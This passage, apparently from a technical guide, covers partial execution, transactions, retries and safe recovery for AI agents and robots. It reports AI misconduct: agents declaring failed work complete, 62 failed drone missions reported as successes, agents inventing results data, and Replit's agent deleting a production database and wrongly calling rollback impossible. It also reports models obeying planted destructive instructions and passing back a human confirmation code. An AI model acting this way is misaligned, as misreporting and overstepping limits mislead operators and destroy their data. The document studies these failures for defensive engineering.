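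Some steps look independent but depend on the same hidden condition. For example, moving one file into a new folder does not depend on moving another, but both moves require the folder to exist.

### The Gemini CLI file loss

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, lost files while trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. He had asked it to rename a folder and move the contents into a new subfolder. Vanlightly read the transcript and retells the sequence in *Remediation*. The command to create the subfolder failed, but the agent treated it as successful. It then moved the files one by one to the nonexistent subfolder, listed the old folder, found it empty and declared this stage complete.

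Moving files to a missing folder can destroy some of them. If there is no folder called `new`, the Windows command `move a.txt new` can rename the file to `new`. The next move gives a second file the same name and replaces the first. Gupta gave this explanation, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The moves overwrote all but one file, according to the database's own summary (AI Incident Database, 2025), and only the last file survived, according to Slashdot's summary of Gupta's post.

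The failed folder creation and the moves that followed are well supported, because Vanlightly worked from the transcript. The overwriting is less certain, because every account of it traces back to Gupta and it requires Windows to have replaced each file without asking for confirmation. Vanlightly writes only that the moves deleted the files.

A rule to stop at the first failure would not have helped by itself, because the agent did not recognize the failure. The program that runs the agent's commands should detect it instead. Most commands return an exit code, which is zero if the command succeeded, and the program can refuse to run the next command if the code is not zero.

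In its final check, the agent also looked in the wrong folder. The source folder would be empty whether the files had been moved successfully or lost. Comparing the new folder with a list of the original files would have revealed the problem, and doing so after the first move would have limited the loss.

### Check everything, then commit once

The customer agent can reduce the risk of a half-finished task by having software check every step of the plan before the agent changes anything. If any step fails the check, the software executes nothing. A malformed email address then stops the task before the agent creates a customer record that would need cleaning up.

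A plan may depend on values that don't exist yet. For example, the agent cannot know a new record's number until the database creates the record, so the plan needs a placeholder such as "the number from step 1", and the software checks the real value when it arrives. The facts may also change before a later step, so that step still needs its version check when it runs.

Next, the agent stages its effects, which means preparing them without activating them. It creates the record as inactive and saves the email as a draft. If the agent is interrupted at this point, only the inactive record and the draft remain, and a clean-up program can delete both.

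A single commit then puts all the staged work into effect. If the customer record and the list of outgoing emails are in the same database, one transaction can activate the record and add the email to the list. A crash before the commit leaves both undone. After the commit, a separate program sends the emails on the list. Engineers call this a transactional outbox. It can still produce duplicate emails, because the program may crash after sending an email but before marking it as sent, and then send it again.

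### Undoing steps with a saga

A single commit is impossible when the steps take place in separate systems that share no transaction. The usual alternative is a saga, a pattern that Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described in 1987. Every step T has a compensating step C that reverses its effect as far as possible. If the first k steps succeed and the next one fails, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order:

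T₁, T₂, …, T_k, C_k, …, C₂, C₁

For the customer agent, the steps and their compensations could be as follows.

| Step | Compensation | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Create the record | Delete it | Copies in other systems |
| Activate the record | Deactivate it | An invoice that the billing program issued in the meantime |
| Send the welcome email | None, except a second email with an apology | The email |

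Compensation can leave some effects of the original action in place. Other programs can see the activated record before the saga deactivates it, and may act on it. A travel agent that cancels a hotel booking may have to pay a fee, and the hotel may already have turned away another guest.

A compensating step can also fail. In the three-step example, about 39 runs in 1,000 need compensation. If each compensating step also succeeds 98% of the time, about one run in 870 still ends half done. The real rate may well be higher, because a network fault that stopped the third step can easily stop the compensation too. Compensating steps should therefore be safe to repeat, and a person has to deal with those that keep failing.

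The agent that caused a problem may be a poor choice for repairing it. When Gupta asked Gemini to reverse its work, it searched for the files in a folder that had never existed. Vanlightly describes another case from the same month, in which Replit's coding agent deleted a user's production database and told the user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data. Vanlightly recommends recovery methods that do not depend on the agent, such as a log that records each operation before it takes effect, old versions of the data, and backups that the agent cannot change. These have to be in place before the agent starts, because a deleted file cannot be restored if there is no copy.

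#### Irreversible steps go last

The welcome email should be the last step because no compensating action can really undo it. By then, nothing can still make the agent abandon the task. If activation fails, the customer never gets an email about an account that does not work.

If a task has two irreversible steps, the one more likely to fail should come first, unless a failure partway through would do much less harm in the other order. Suppose an agent must make a bank transfer, which fails 5% of the time, and send an email about it, which fails 1% of the time. If it sends the email first, then in 0.99 × 5% = 4.95% of runs the customer is told about a transfer that didn't happen. If it makes the transfer first, then in 0.95 × 1% = 0.95% of runs the transfer happens but the email is missing. The transfer should come first here, both because it is more likely to fail and because a missing email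 does less harm than a false one.

### Transactions for AI agents

Researchers have built several of these defences into the software between agents and their tools. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) and *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) hold back emails and other external actions until the whole task has passed its checks. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) applies a similar idea to data analysis with an agent called ACID-Agent.

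| | Changes that can be undone | Emails and other outward actions | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | Makes them at once and compensates if the task fails, or holds them back | Holds them until the commit | Injected faults, agents competing for the same records |
| Cordon | Makes them in a private copy of the files | Holds them until the commit | Risky tasks, rollback of file changes |
| ACID-Agent | Keeps only those that pass validation | Outside the experiments | Data-analysis tasks |

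#### Atomix

Atomix puts an adapter in front of each tool. The adapter declares which records a call reads or changes and whether its effect is reversible. For an irreversible call, such as sending an email, Atomix gives the agent an acknowledgement that the call is queued, and sends the email only when the transaction commits.

Before that, the transaction must be sealed, after which it can add no more reads or effects. Atomix also makes sure that no earlier work on the same records is still unfinished. It gives transactions numbers, called epochs, that set their order. A transaction T may commit only if

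frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T uses

Here e(T) is the latest epoch among the reads and effects of T. The frontier of a resource reaches that number only after all earlier transactions that use the resource have finished. If the customer agent has epoch 7 and a colleague's agent with epoch 5 is still correcting the same record, Atomix holds the welcome email. If the correction changes something the customer agent has already read, Atomix aborts the customer agent's transaction, and the agent can retry with current data.

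Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery on the retail tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves the customers of an online shop. They made 30% of the tool calls go wrong and counted a task as a clean success only if it left no duplicates, leftovers or unfinished compensation. Atomix succeeded in 17 of 30 tasks (57%), effectively tying with a method that restores a saved state and replays the calls, which succeeded in 16 (53%). Six other methods succeeded in at most 7%.

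Those two methods produced different results in a test with emails. In 500 trials, something went wrong that should have stopped an email from going out.

| Method | Emails sent by mistake, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Separate reserve, confirm and cancel calls for each tool | 0 |
| Restore a saved state and replay | 200 |
| Saga | 400 |
| No transactions | 500 |
| Atomix with the email wrongly classified | 300 |

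All these methods are fair comparisons except the deliberately misclassified one, and every baseline delivered all 500 valid emails in a matching test. The saga did badly because its email had already gone out when the task failed. A saga that sent the email last would probably have done much better, so the result is mainly evidence for delaying irreversible steps. The separate reserve, confirm and cancel calls were just as safe as Atomix but took about 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

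Atomix depends on correct declarations, as the misclassified email shows. In further tests, a wrong effect class let 17 of 200 irreversible actions through, and declaring too few of the affected records led to 66 conflicts in 200 cases. Atomix also cannot control a tool that the agent reaches without an adapter.

Holding an email back until the commit also means that the agent gets no real result before then, so a later step in the same transaction cannot use one. If a transaction contains two irreversible actions, Atomix has to release them one after the other. If the second keeps failing, Atomix can only record which action went out and which did not. The prototype runs in a single process, and Mohammadi and colleagues do not claim that it prevents all duplicates after a crash.

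#### Cordon

Cordon gives the agent a private view of its files, called shadow state. The agent can read its changes there, but they do not reach the real files until the commit. Cordon holds outward actions in an outbox. It records which results the agent derived from which sources, so it can evaluate the task as a whole.

A series of harmless steps can add up to a harmful action. In one of the paper's examples, an agent investigating a service failure reads a log that contains a secret key, summarizes it and prepares a message for a chat channel. Each step is normal, but together they could publish the key. A check that examines each call separately is unlikely to detect this.

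Chen and colleagues built 45 risky tasks to test Cordon. An unprotected agent caused the forbidden effect in all 45. Defences modelled on existing methods stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. The team built the tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon tracks, which makes the perfect score less impressive. Cordon hardly affected success rates on two ordinary benchmarks: 90.0% compared with 87.5% on τ-bench, and 100% in both cases on command-line tasks.

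The rollback test is more relevant to partial execution. In each of 15 trials, an agent made a bad change to some files, the system undid it, and a program checked whether work could continue. Cordon's rollback took a median of 4.2 ms, left no differences, and passed all 15 checks. Two common commands in Git, a program that tracks versions of files, left a median of 73 differences and passed none, because they restored only the files Git was tracking and the agent had also created new ones. Adding a command to delete untracked files raised the score to 12 of 15. The remaining failures came from file permissions, which Git did not fully restore. "Undo" therefore needs a definition, because a tool may restore only the contents of some files.

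Cordon cannot undo an email after releasing it. If it crashes during the release, it resends the email only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise it leaves the case for an audit or compensation. Cordon also does not cover plugins whose effects it cannot observe.

#### Agentic Transaction

ACID-Agent takes its name from ACID, the four properties (atomicity, consistency, isolation and durability) that database transactions are meant to have. It works in short units, and in each one it explores the data without changing anything, writes and runs code, and validates the result. If validation fails, ACID-Agent throws away the attempt and tries again, up to twice.

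Validation checks for execution errors and uses a language model to review the work. It also uses a small model to estimate how much the evidence raises the probability of the agent's decision. If the probability hardly rises, the decision may be a guess.

Sun and colleagues tested ACID-Agent on KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks. With the model Qwen3.5-397B, it scored 74.6%, while Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, scored 64.0% with the same model. With the stronger GLM-5.2, the lead shrank to 3.2 percentage points (77.4% versus 74.2%), and the cost per task was about five times as high.

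In another comparison, ACID-Agent scored 90.0% on environmental science tasks, but its score fell to 78.3% when failed steps could change the workspace and stay in the model's memory. A half-finished attempt can therefore mislead the model as well as damage the files.

Forgetting a failed attempt is sensible only if its effects are gone. If the customer agent sends the email, fails at a later step and deletes the attempt from its memory, it may send the email again. The experiments did not test this because they involved data analysis, with no emails, payments or machines. Validation also relies on models' estimates, so a confident mistake can pass and become permanent.

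### Aborting with a load in the gripper

A robot often cannot undo a half-finished action, and it may not be able to stop safely partway through. If the model crashes while the example robot is moving a pot from a table to a shelf, the right response depends on how far the robot has got.

| When the task is aborted | Safe completion |
|---|---|
| The gripper is open and has not touched the pot | Hold still, or withdraw along a clear path |
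| The gripper has closed, but the pot is still on the table | Open the gripper and withdraw |
| The pot is in the air | Lower it onto a clear surface, then let go |
| The pot is partly on the shelf | Push it on until it is stable, then let go |

In the last row, finishing the original movement is safer than reversing it, because a pot with one edge on the shelf may tip when the arm pulls back. Holding still can be a good temporary choice in every row, but the motors may overheat or the battery may run out if nobody comes. If a person's hand is between the pot and the table, the robot should hold the pot where it is.

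Setting the pot down takes time and working parts. If the arm lowers it by 30 cm at 10 cm/s, the movement takes three seconds, or 150 arm commands. The robot needs a controller that can issue these commands without the model, and the robot should find a clear place for the pot before lifting it. As with Wabersich and Zeilinger's safety filter, the robot should start a movement only if it already has a safe way to end it.

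Physical work also has irreversible steps. A robot that cuts a board too short can fetch another, but it can't restore the first. It should therefore finish all measurements and checks before cutting, as the agent should before sending its email. Stopping partway through a cut also needs a procedure. A milling machine should usually lift its rotating tool clear of the material before it stops the spindle, since a tool that stops inside the material can jam or break. An emergency stop must still be able to interrupt this sequence, because protecting a person matters more than saving the tool.

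### Retries are repeated commands

A retry is the software equivalent of the hold strategy, and its effect also depends on what the command sets. An agent can safely repeat "set the customer's status to active", because the second request changes nothing. Repeating "add 10 euros of credit" adds another 10 euros each time, just as repeating a command to move 2 cm forward moves a robot another 2 cm. Engineers call a request idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.

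If the customer agent retried each failed step once, and the retries also succeeded 98% of the time, the share of incomplete runs would fall from 5.9% to about 0.1%. This estimate assumes that a failed step had no effect, but the agent often can't tell whether that is true.

Suppose the agent asks the mail server to send the welcome email and gets no answer for ten seconds. The request may never have arrived, or the server may have sent the email and only its answer got lost. Engineers call the second case a timeout after dispatch. The agent can't tell which happened. If it tries again, the customer may get two emails, and if it gives up, the customer may get none.

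#### Giving each action a key

An idempotency key lets the server tell a retry from a new request. The agent attaches a key, such as `welcome-customer-481`, to the request. The server executes the request and stores the key with the result. If a request with the same key arrives later, the server returns the stored result without executing the request again.

The server has to store the key and the effect in one transaction. If it adds the 10 euros and then crashes before saving the key, the retry adds another 10. The server also has to keep the key for longer than the agent might retry.

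The agent must use the same key for every attempt at one action. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compute the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time interval. If software recomputes such a key for each attempt, a retry gets a new key when it falls into the next interval or when the model has reworded an email before trying again. The server then treats the retry as a new request. Two deliberately identical purchases could also get the same key, and the server would drop one. It is safer to create the key when the agent decides on the action, save it before the first attempt, and reuse it until the outcome is clear.

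#### Looking before trying again

Many services do not support idempotency keys, so the agent also needs a way to check whether the first attempt worked. For example, it could look for an email in the mail system's log and resend it only if it is missing.

The check should return "done", "not done" or "unknown". Large databases often keep several copies of their data, and a copy may take a few seconds to receive an update, so a record that exists may seem to be missing if the agent looks too soon. If the copies can be up to five seconds behind, a record that is missing after one second should count as "unknown", and the agent should wait and look again.

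The check must cover the whole intended result. If it tests only whether an invoice exists, an invoice with no amount will pass.

#### The 300-run experiment

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compared immediate retries with this method in a simulator. They used two tasks: the customer agent's task, with exactly one welcome message allowed, and entering an invoice and marking it as recorded. The simulator produced timeouts after dispatch, delayed updates, partial updates and conflicts with other programs. At the highest of three fault levels, these faults had probabilities of 35%, 25%, 15% and 10%, respectively.

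The agent used a single model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. In one version, the agent was told to retry failed calls without checking and to use no keys. In the other, software around the tools checked the outcome before any retry and attached a key. Both versions could retry a call once. The experiment had 300 runs, with 25 for each combination of the two tasks, three fault levels and two versions.

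| Task and fault level | Success: retry at once | Success: check first | Duplicates: retry at once | Duplicates: check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

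On the customer task at the high fault level, runs with duplicate actions fell from 18 of 25 to 5, and successful runs rose from 16 to all 25. But success alone is a poor measure. On the invoice task at the high fault level, the agent that retried immediately reached the right final state in 96% of runs but repeated an action in 76% of them.

For the customer task, the reduction in duplicates was clearest at the high fault level (p = 0.0005). The p-values at the low and medium levels were 0.0502 and 0.0622, just above the usual limit of 0.05, so the figures do not quite support the paper's description of the reduction as significant in every setting.

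The 100% success rate does not show that every customer got exactly one email, since 20% of those runs contained a duplicate action. The paper's formal condition for this task covers the customer's status and activation time, but not the number of messages.

#### Checking without retrying

In a separate test of the customer task at the medium fault level, a version that checked the outcome and never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs and produced duplicates in about 20%. The success and duplicate rates were about 72% and 28% for checking and then retrying, and about 58% and 42% for retrying at once. These figures are not comparable with those in the table because this test used a different configuration.

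Checking alone did at least as well as checking and retrying, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from the check. However, none of the four simulated faults was a request lost on its way to the server, which is when a retry helps most. An agent on a bad network might therefore benefit more from retries than this one did.

The paper's printed procedure also has a gap after the last retry, because it reports failure without checking the result. If only one retry is allowed, the agent would report every retried action as failed, even those that worked. This may be only a slip in the printed version, but it is an easy mistake to make in real code. The software should check the last attempt too, and report "unknown" if the outcome is still unclear.

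The experiment tested one model on two short tasks in a simulator, and the team wrote the checks for each task by hand. Real services fail in other ways, and nobody has yet shown that software can write reliable checks for an unfamiliar tool.

#### When the outcome stays unknown

Sometimes the agent has no key, and the check gives no clear answer. As with an unfinished check, the choice then depends on which mistake would do more harm. Let q be the probability that the first attempt worked, D the harm of a duplicate and M the harm of a missing action. Retrying does less expected harm if

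qD < (1 − q)M

Suppose an agent cannot tell whether its first attempt worked, and half of such attempts did. It should retry whenever a missing action would be worse than a duplicate. For example, it should resend a fire alarm message, because a second message does little harm compared with none arriving. It should not retry a large payment until somebody has checked the account.

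## Reporting the failure and resuming work

Before an agent resends an email, or a robot drives on after braking in a corridor, it has to find out what has already been done. The model may have crashed in the meantime, and the person who comes to help may not have seen what happened, so both need a record that other software kept during the action.

### What to record

The record should separate what the model proposed, what the software issued, what sensors or servers observed, and what remains undone.

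| | Robot | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Drive 2 m at 1.0 m/s with the cup | Create the record, activate it, send the email |
| Issued | Drive 2 m at 0.3 m/s, because a filter lowered the speed | The requests to create and activate the record |
| Observed | The base stopped after 0.8 m, with the cup in the gripper | The record exists, but the activation request got no answer |
| Undone | 1.2 m of the drive | The email, and perhaps the activation |

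Differences between the rows help locate the fault. If the issued command differs from the proposal, a check or repair changed it. If the observation differs from the issued command, the cause is probably in the motors, the network or the surroundings.

Each entry in the failure report needs a time, and "unknown" must be allowed as a value. The operator also needs a short version of the report that begins with whether the robot still has power, whether it is holding something, and whether it could start moving.

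### Why "failed" is too little

If the mail server returns only the word "failed", at least four things may have happened. The server may be overloaded, so the same request would work in a minute. The address may be malformed, so the agent has to correct it. The customer may have opted out of emails, so the agent should stop. Or the server may have sent the email and then crashed while updating its log, so a retry would send a second one. The agent receives the same word in all four cases, and that word doesn't rule out a retry.

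A good failure message gives the cause, whether the action took effect, and what must change before a retry. An example is "Email not sent. Customer 481 has not consented. Do not retry unless the customer consents."

In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) gave a coding agent a data service that refused it access. With the ordinary error message, the agent made an average of 7.7 requests when it used the model Qwen3-8B and 3.8 with Qwen3-32B, although retrying could not get it permission. It wrote a results file with invented data in 33% of runs with Qwen3-8B and 50% with Qwen3-32B. When software added a note that retrying would not help and that the agent should tell the user, the agent made one request and reported the problem in all 12 runs. The test had only six tasks per model.

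Models can also retry too rarely. In another of the team's tests, the right response to a temporary fault was to repeat the call, but five of six models did so in at most 37% of cases. The team did not measure what harm repeated calls might do. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) accepts a retry after a timeout only if an idempotency key protects it or there is proof that the first attempt did not run.

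Small differences in wording can also affect whether a model reuses a valid key. In the RetryBench tests, GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the software labeled a second key "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labeled "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models always reused the valid key.

The component with direct information about the cause of a failure should write the error message. Woo and colleagues tested software that inferred the cause from the error text. It gave the right advice for only 29.8% of the visible errors in ToolMaze, a benchmark with faulty tools, but success on those errors still rose by 14.2 percentage points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones. With a program that was given the cause of each fault, success rose by a further 16.8 and 18.5 points, respectively. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues suggest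 that services offer a status endpoint where an agent can look up what happened to an operation.

The failed attempt should also stay in the model's conversation. When an error could not be fixed, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped in 95% of cases if the conversation was left unchanged. It stopped in 2% if the software replaced the failed call with a note in an earlier message, and in 100% if the software kept the call and put the same note in a new message after it. Removing a failed call before a restart can therefore make the model less likely to stop when it should.

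### Failed flights that models reported as successes

An agent may also tell its operator that a task succeeded when it failed. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes a server through which language models command drones. Ramos Silva and Burke tested it on ten missions, mostly in simulation, and judged the results from flight data instead of the models' own accounts.

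Of 1,037 scored trials, 123 failed, and the model reported 62 of those failures to the operator as successes. In 30 of the 62 cases, the server had composed the false report and the model repeated it. These were the three largest of 17 failure categories:

| What went wrong | Failed trials |
|---|---|
| The model sent the next command without checking that the drone had arrived | 20 |
| The server accepted a mission but left parts of it unflown | 16 |
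| The model carried out a destructive command planted in its instructions | 13 |

In the first category, the server's "success" status meant only that it had accepted the movement command. The tool's description explained this and included an instruction to check for arrival, but the models reported success in all 20 trials. In the second category, the models repeated the server's false completion report in 10 of the 16 trials. These are probably the 30 reports that the study attributes to the server. If so, the models were also partly at fault for the first 20.

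Some models also reported success in messages that contained evidence of failure. One wrote "MISSION COMPLETE" in a message that gave its position as 1,209 m from the launch point. But no model reported success in the 18 failed trials where the error was plainly visible.

Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that the component that holds the state must report the mission's status. Their server reported that missions were complete although it held only the current leg of the route, and the whole mission existed only in the model's conversation. For the customer agent, this means the line "email sent" should come from the mail server's log. Ordinary software can fill in that line, and the model can add an explanation.

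State held outside the model also survives a crash. In one simulated survey, the server held the mission, and the team killed the program that had started the mission. With nothing connected to the server, the drone reached four more points on its list. A new program then rejoined the mission at 96% progress. When models supervised missions of this kind, six of nine trials failed, but the comparison is uneven because a script rather than a model started the first flight.

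The component that holds the state can still be wrong if its sensors give false readings. On one real drone, air from the rotors cooled the barometer, which then indicated a climb. The autopilot lowered the drone to compensate, while the altitude display stayed steady. Only a second, independent measurement can reveal such an error.

#### Why 12% is not a general failure rate

The 123 failures are 11.9% of the scored trials, but the trials are not a sample of normal drone use. They come from seven test campaigns with different models and numbers of repetitions. Two of the ten missions tested whether the system would prevent a dangerous action, and 49 trials in which a model refused such an order count as successes. Under a stricter rule that counts these refusals as failures, 172 trials failed (16.6%). A few models also had a large effect on the totals. For example, Grok 4.20 with reasoning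 switched off carried out a planted command in all ten of its trials of the mission that included one.

The team flew 1,070 trials. It left out 23 that it declared void and ten in which its own equipment had spoiled the only flight. It also fixed faults in the server and repeated the affected trials, which reduced the server's share of the false reports from about five-eighths to just under half. After the flights, the team changed several settings, and every change favoured success. For example, it raised the distance that counted as arrival from 15 m to 20 m, which turned three failures into successes.

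The count of 62 also leaves out some false reports. In some flights with real drones, models reported that the drone had hovered for about ten seconds when it had hovered for 2.6 to 5.1 seconds. These flights passed because duration was not part of the scoring.

An operator may care more about what share of success reports are false. If all 914 successful trials had ended with a report of success, 62 of 976 such reports, or about 6%, would have been false. The true share in these tests was higher because some successful trials ended with a refusal.

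### Resuming in the right order

After a fallback, the robot or agent should resume in this order:

1. Keep the fallback latched, which means that it stays in force after its cause has gone.
2. Clear all queued commands.
3. Take a fresh observation.
4. Check that the goal and the permissions are still valid.
5. Make a new plan from the current state.
6. Restart slowly, with a person's consent if the situation calls for it.

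A simple watchdog has no latch, so the base may drive off again at 1.0 m/s as soon as the next valid command arrives, even if somebody has stepped in front of it.

Clearing the queues does not remove commands that are still travelling through the network. The controller can reject these if every command carries a number that goes up by one each time the system stops. After the third stop, it accepts only commands marked 4, so a late command marked 3 has no effect.

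After coming to rest, the robot should take a fresh observation and check what is in its gripper. Ramos Silva and Burke's server still accepts commands to land, return or hold position when the drone's state is unknown or out of date, but it refuses commands to take off or fly somewhere new until current data arrive.

The goal may have changed during the stop. A colleague may have activated the customer's record or fetched the cup, and an approval may have expired. Unlike the rest of the old plan, a new plan takes these changes into account.

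Recovery should also be complete before the task continues. *When to Intervene?* (2026), a study of errors in language-model agents, found that agents completed more tasks when they fully recovered from an error. Agents that only partly recovered did about as well as those that did not recover at all. This is only a correlation, and errors that are hard to recover from may be more common in harder tasks.

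A slow restart limits the harm if one of these checks was wrong. The example robot, whose brakes take 0.1 s to engage, stops within 4 cm at 0.2 m/s, compared with 60 cm at full speed.

A human has to give consent through a channel the model cannot use. The drone server required a confirmation code for dangerous commands, but it sent the code to the model. Some models that had received planted instructions returned the code and switched off the motors of a simulated drone. A physical button or a separate app for the operator would avoid this.

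### Manual and automatic reset

The EU's Machinery Directive (2006/42/EC) requires that a machine start, or restart after any kind of stop, only when somebody deliberately operates a control meant for that purpose. Releasing an emergency stop must only permit a restart, not trigger one, so the operator needs one action to reset the stop and another to start the machine. Otherwise, a machine could start while a worker is reaching inside to clear a jam.

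The directive makes an exception for machines in automatic mode, which may restart without human intervention if this does not create a hazard. The designer must therefore decide, for each cause of a stop, whether software can establish that a restart is safe.

| Cause of the stop | Suitable reset |
|---|---|
| Short Wi-Fi gap, with a clear path | Automatic, after the checks above |
| Unexpected contact | Manual, after somebody has looked at the robot |
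| Emergency stop | Manual reset, then a separate start command |
| Model provider unavailable, with the customer record inactive | Automatic, if the approval is still valid |
| Unclear whether a payment went through | Manual, after somebody has checked the account |

Manual reset is not always safer than automatic restart, because an operator who has to reset a robot 20 times per shift for harmless Wi-Fi gaps will probably start pressing the button without looking.

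### Oscillation between stopping and starting

Automatic reset can make a robot switch repeatedly between normal operation and its fallback. Suppose the example robot stops when it measures a person less than 1.0 m away and drives when the distance is greater. If somebody stands 1.0 m away, small measurement errors will make the robot start and stop over and over.

Waiting for ten clear readings in a row helps less than one might expect. If each reading has an independent 50% chance of being clear, getting ten in a row takes 2,046 readings on average, or about 41 seconds at 50 readings a second.

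Resuming should require stronger evidence than stopping. The robot could stop after a single reading below 1.0 m and resume only after ten readings in a row above 1.2 m. Engineers call this gap between thresholds hysteresis. If the measurement errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 cm, a person at 1.0 m produces a reading above 1.2 m about three times in 100,000, so ten in a row will practically never happen. ActFovea's hold, which ends only after enough fresh images, also requires more than one good reading.

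Hysteresis does not help when the fallback temporarily removes the problem. If the robot loses Wi-Fi in a doorway and reverses into the corridor, the signal there may be excellent. The robot then resumes, drives into the same doorway and loses the signal again. To break the loop, it needs a limit on attempts, after which it chooses another route or stays put and calls a person.

### Backtrack and retracing the arm's motion

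Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, tested Backtrack, a recovery method that uses separate thresholds, a waiting period and a limit on attempts. It adds a small neural network to a VLA to estimate, from the VLA's internal values, the probability that the current attempt will fail. They trained the network on the VLA's own successful and failed runs.

When the estimate exceeds a threshold, a controller pauses the VLA and moves the arm back along its recent path. The unchanged VLA then tries again from there. In one version, the arm goes back a fixed number of steps. In the other, it goes back until the estimate falls below a lower threshold, within a minimum and maximum number of steps. For the model SmolVLA, retracing starts above 0.97 and ends below 0.2.

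The controller records how the arm actually moved, not what the VLA commanded. If a table blocked the arm, reversing the commands would try to undo a movement the arm never made.

Landeg and Tambe tested three VLAs in simulation, with 2,500 runs for each VLA with Backtrack and 2,500 without. These are the results on the long tasks of LIBERO-Long:

| VLA | Success without Backtrack | Success with Backtrack | Reduction in failures |
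|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 68.4% | 19% |
| π0.5 | 94.7% | 96.3% | 30% |
| π0-FAST | 85.3% | 92.4% | 48% |

Both versions had the same step limit, and retracing counted towards it, so the gain did not come from extra steps. On three sets of shorter tasks, the effect was mostly small, and in three of the nine comparisons the success rate fell slightly.

False alarms can explain why. If S and F are the shares of runs that succeed and fail without Backtrack, b is the fraction of successes it disrupts, and c is the fraction of failures it rescues, the success rate changes by

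cF − bS

On one set of short tasks, π0.5 already succeeded in 99.2% of runs, so disrupting 1% of those successes would lose more runs than rescuing every failure could gain. On LIBERO-Long, a threshold of 0.90 with long retreats lowered π0.5's success rate by 1.9 percentage points, perhaps because the retreats used up too many steps.

Some of Backtrack's settings would be wrong for a safety stop. After each retreat, the controller ignores the failure estimate for a set number of steps (50 in the runs shown in the table). After three retreats, it switches the trigger off and the VLA continues unassisted. These settings are reasonable for finishing more simulated tasks, but a robot near people should stay stopped after its last permitted attempt, and its collision stop should remain active during any waiting period.

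#### When retracing is unsafe

Retracing a motion returns the arm to roughly where it was, but doesn't put back the objects it moved. If the arm has knocked over a bottle, the bottle may now lie in its path. The arm may also pass through a space that somebody has since reached into. Reversing a robot's base has the same problem.

Retracing can also be dangerous if the controller replays the gripper commands in reverse, as it did in the LIBERO tests. Retracing past a grasp then opens the gripper. If the arm had lifted a cup from a tray and somebody had then removed the tray, the arm would lower the cup to where the tray had been and drop it. Retracing past a release would close the gripper, perhaps on the hand of a person taking the cup.

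The robot should therefore retrace only if a current view shows that the path is clear. It should leave the gripper command unchanged and go back no further than the last grasp or release. Landeg and Tambe did not test these precautions, or any physical robot.

Checking a fresh observation before returning control does not guarantee that the next attempt succeeds. In *Body and Soul* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra supervised a vision-language-action model (VLA) in 200 simulated scenes. When progress stalled, the supervisor first reworded the instruction and could then take over the arm for a limited number of steps. After a takeover, it checked a fresh observation before returning control. The success rate rose from 57.5% for the VLA alone to 70.5% with the supervisor. The supervisor rescued 37 of the VLA's 85 failures, but 11 of the 115 scenes that the VLA had solved alone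 now failed. In a separate check of 35 failed attempts at individual skills, 22 still missed their goal after the supervisor intervened.

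## Testing the fallbacks and judging whether they are adequate

Fallbacks and recovery routines run only after something goes wrong, so a system can work well for months with a broken fallback. The faulty code in Google's Service Control went unnoticed through a region-by-region release because no policy change triggered it. Engineers can find such problems earlier by causing faults on purpose to see how the system responds, a method called fault injection.

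### How to inject a fault

1. Write down the expected safe state, the time limit and the evidence that would count as a pass.
2. Run the task without the fault to make sure that it works.
3. Cause the fault where a real one would occur, at a chosen moment in the task.
4. Check in the log that the fault took effect.
5. Measure the response with something outside the system.
6. Leave the fault in place to see whether the safe state lasts, then remove it and watch the restart.
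7. Repeat the test at other moments, speeds and loads.

To test the watchdog, the tester should block the network link, because calling the braking function directly would show only that the brakes work. The tester can time the robot's stop with a camera beside the corridor and count the agent's emails in a test mailbox, instead of relying on either system's own reports.

A test's result can depend on when the fault occurs. Suppose the task takes 10 seconds and the arm's software has a bug that matters only if a fault occurs in the 20 ms when the gripper closes. A fault at a random moment has a 0.2% chance of exposing the bug, so the tester would need about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Triggering faults at the transitions is much quicker. For the customer agent, six tests cover the main transitions. The tester kills the program just before each of its three requests, and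 just after the server has carried out each one.

The spacing of faults matters too. A test with one false reading would not have found the weakness on Qantas flight 72, which appeared only when two spikes came 1.2 seconds apart.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies for operators of industrial control systems, recommends testing in stages. Early tests can use simple setups that are quick to repeat. Later tests should use more realistic equipment, including real hardware, before the AI system goes into production for further tests. The example robot could go from a simulator to its real controller with simulated motors, and then to an empty corridor at 0.2 m/s. The customer agent could start with a copy of the database and a mail server that doesn't deliver messages.

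### A test table for the robot and the agent

The time limits have to come from the design. Suppose the robot's watchdog fires 0.3 s after the last valid command, and a separate check detects a frozen image within 0.5 s. The brakes take 0.1 s to engage, and the base needs another second to stop from 1.0 m/s. The base should therefore stop within 1.4 s of the last valid command, or within 1.6 s of the image freezing. The arm moves at 0.5 m/s and can stop in 0.25 s. In every test, the cup must also stay in the gripper.

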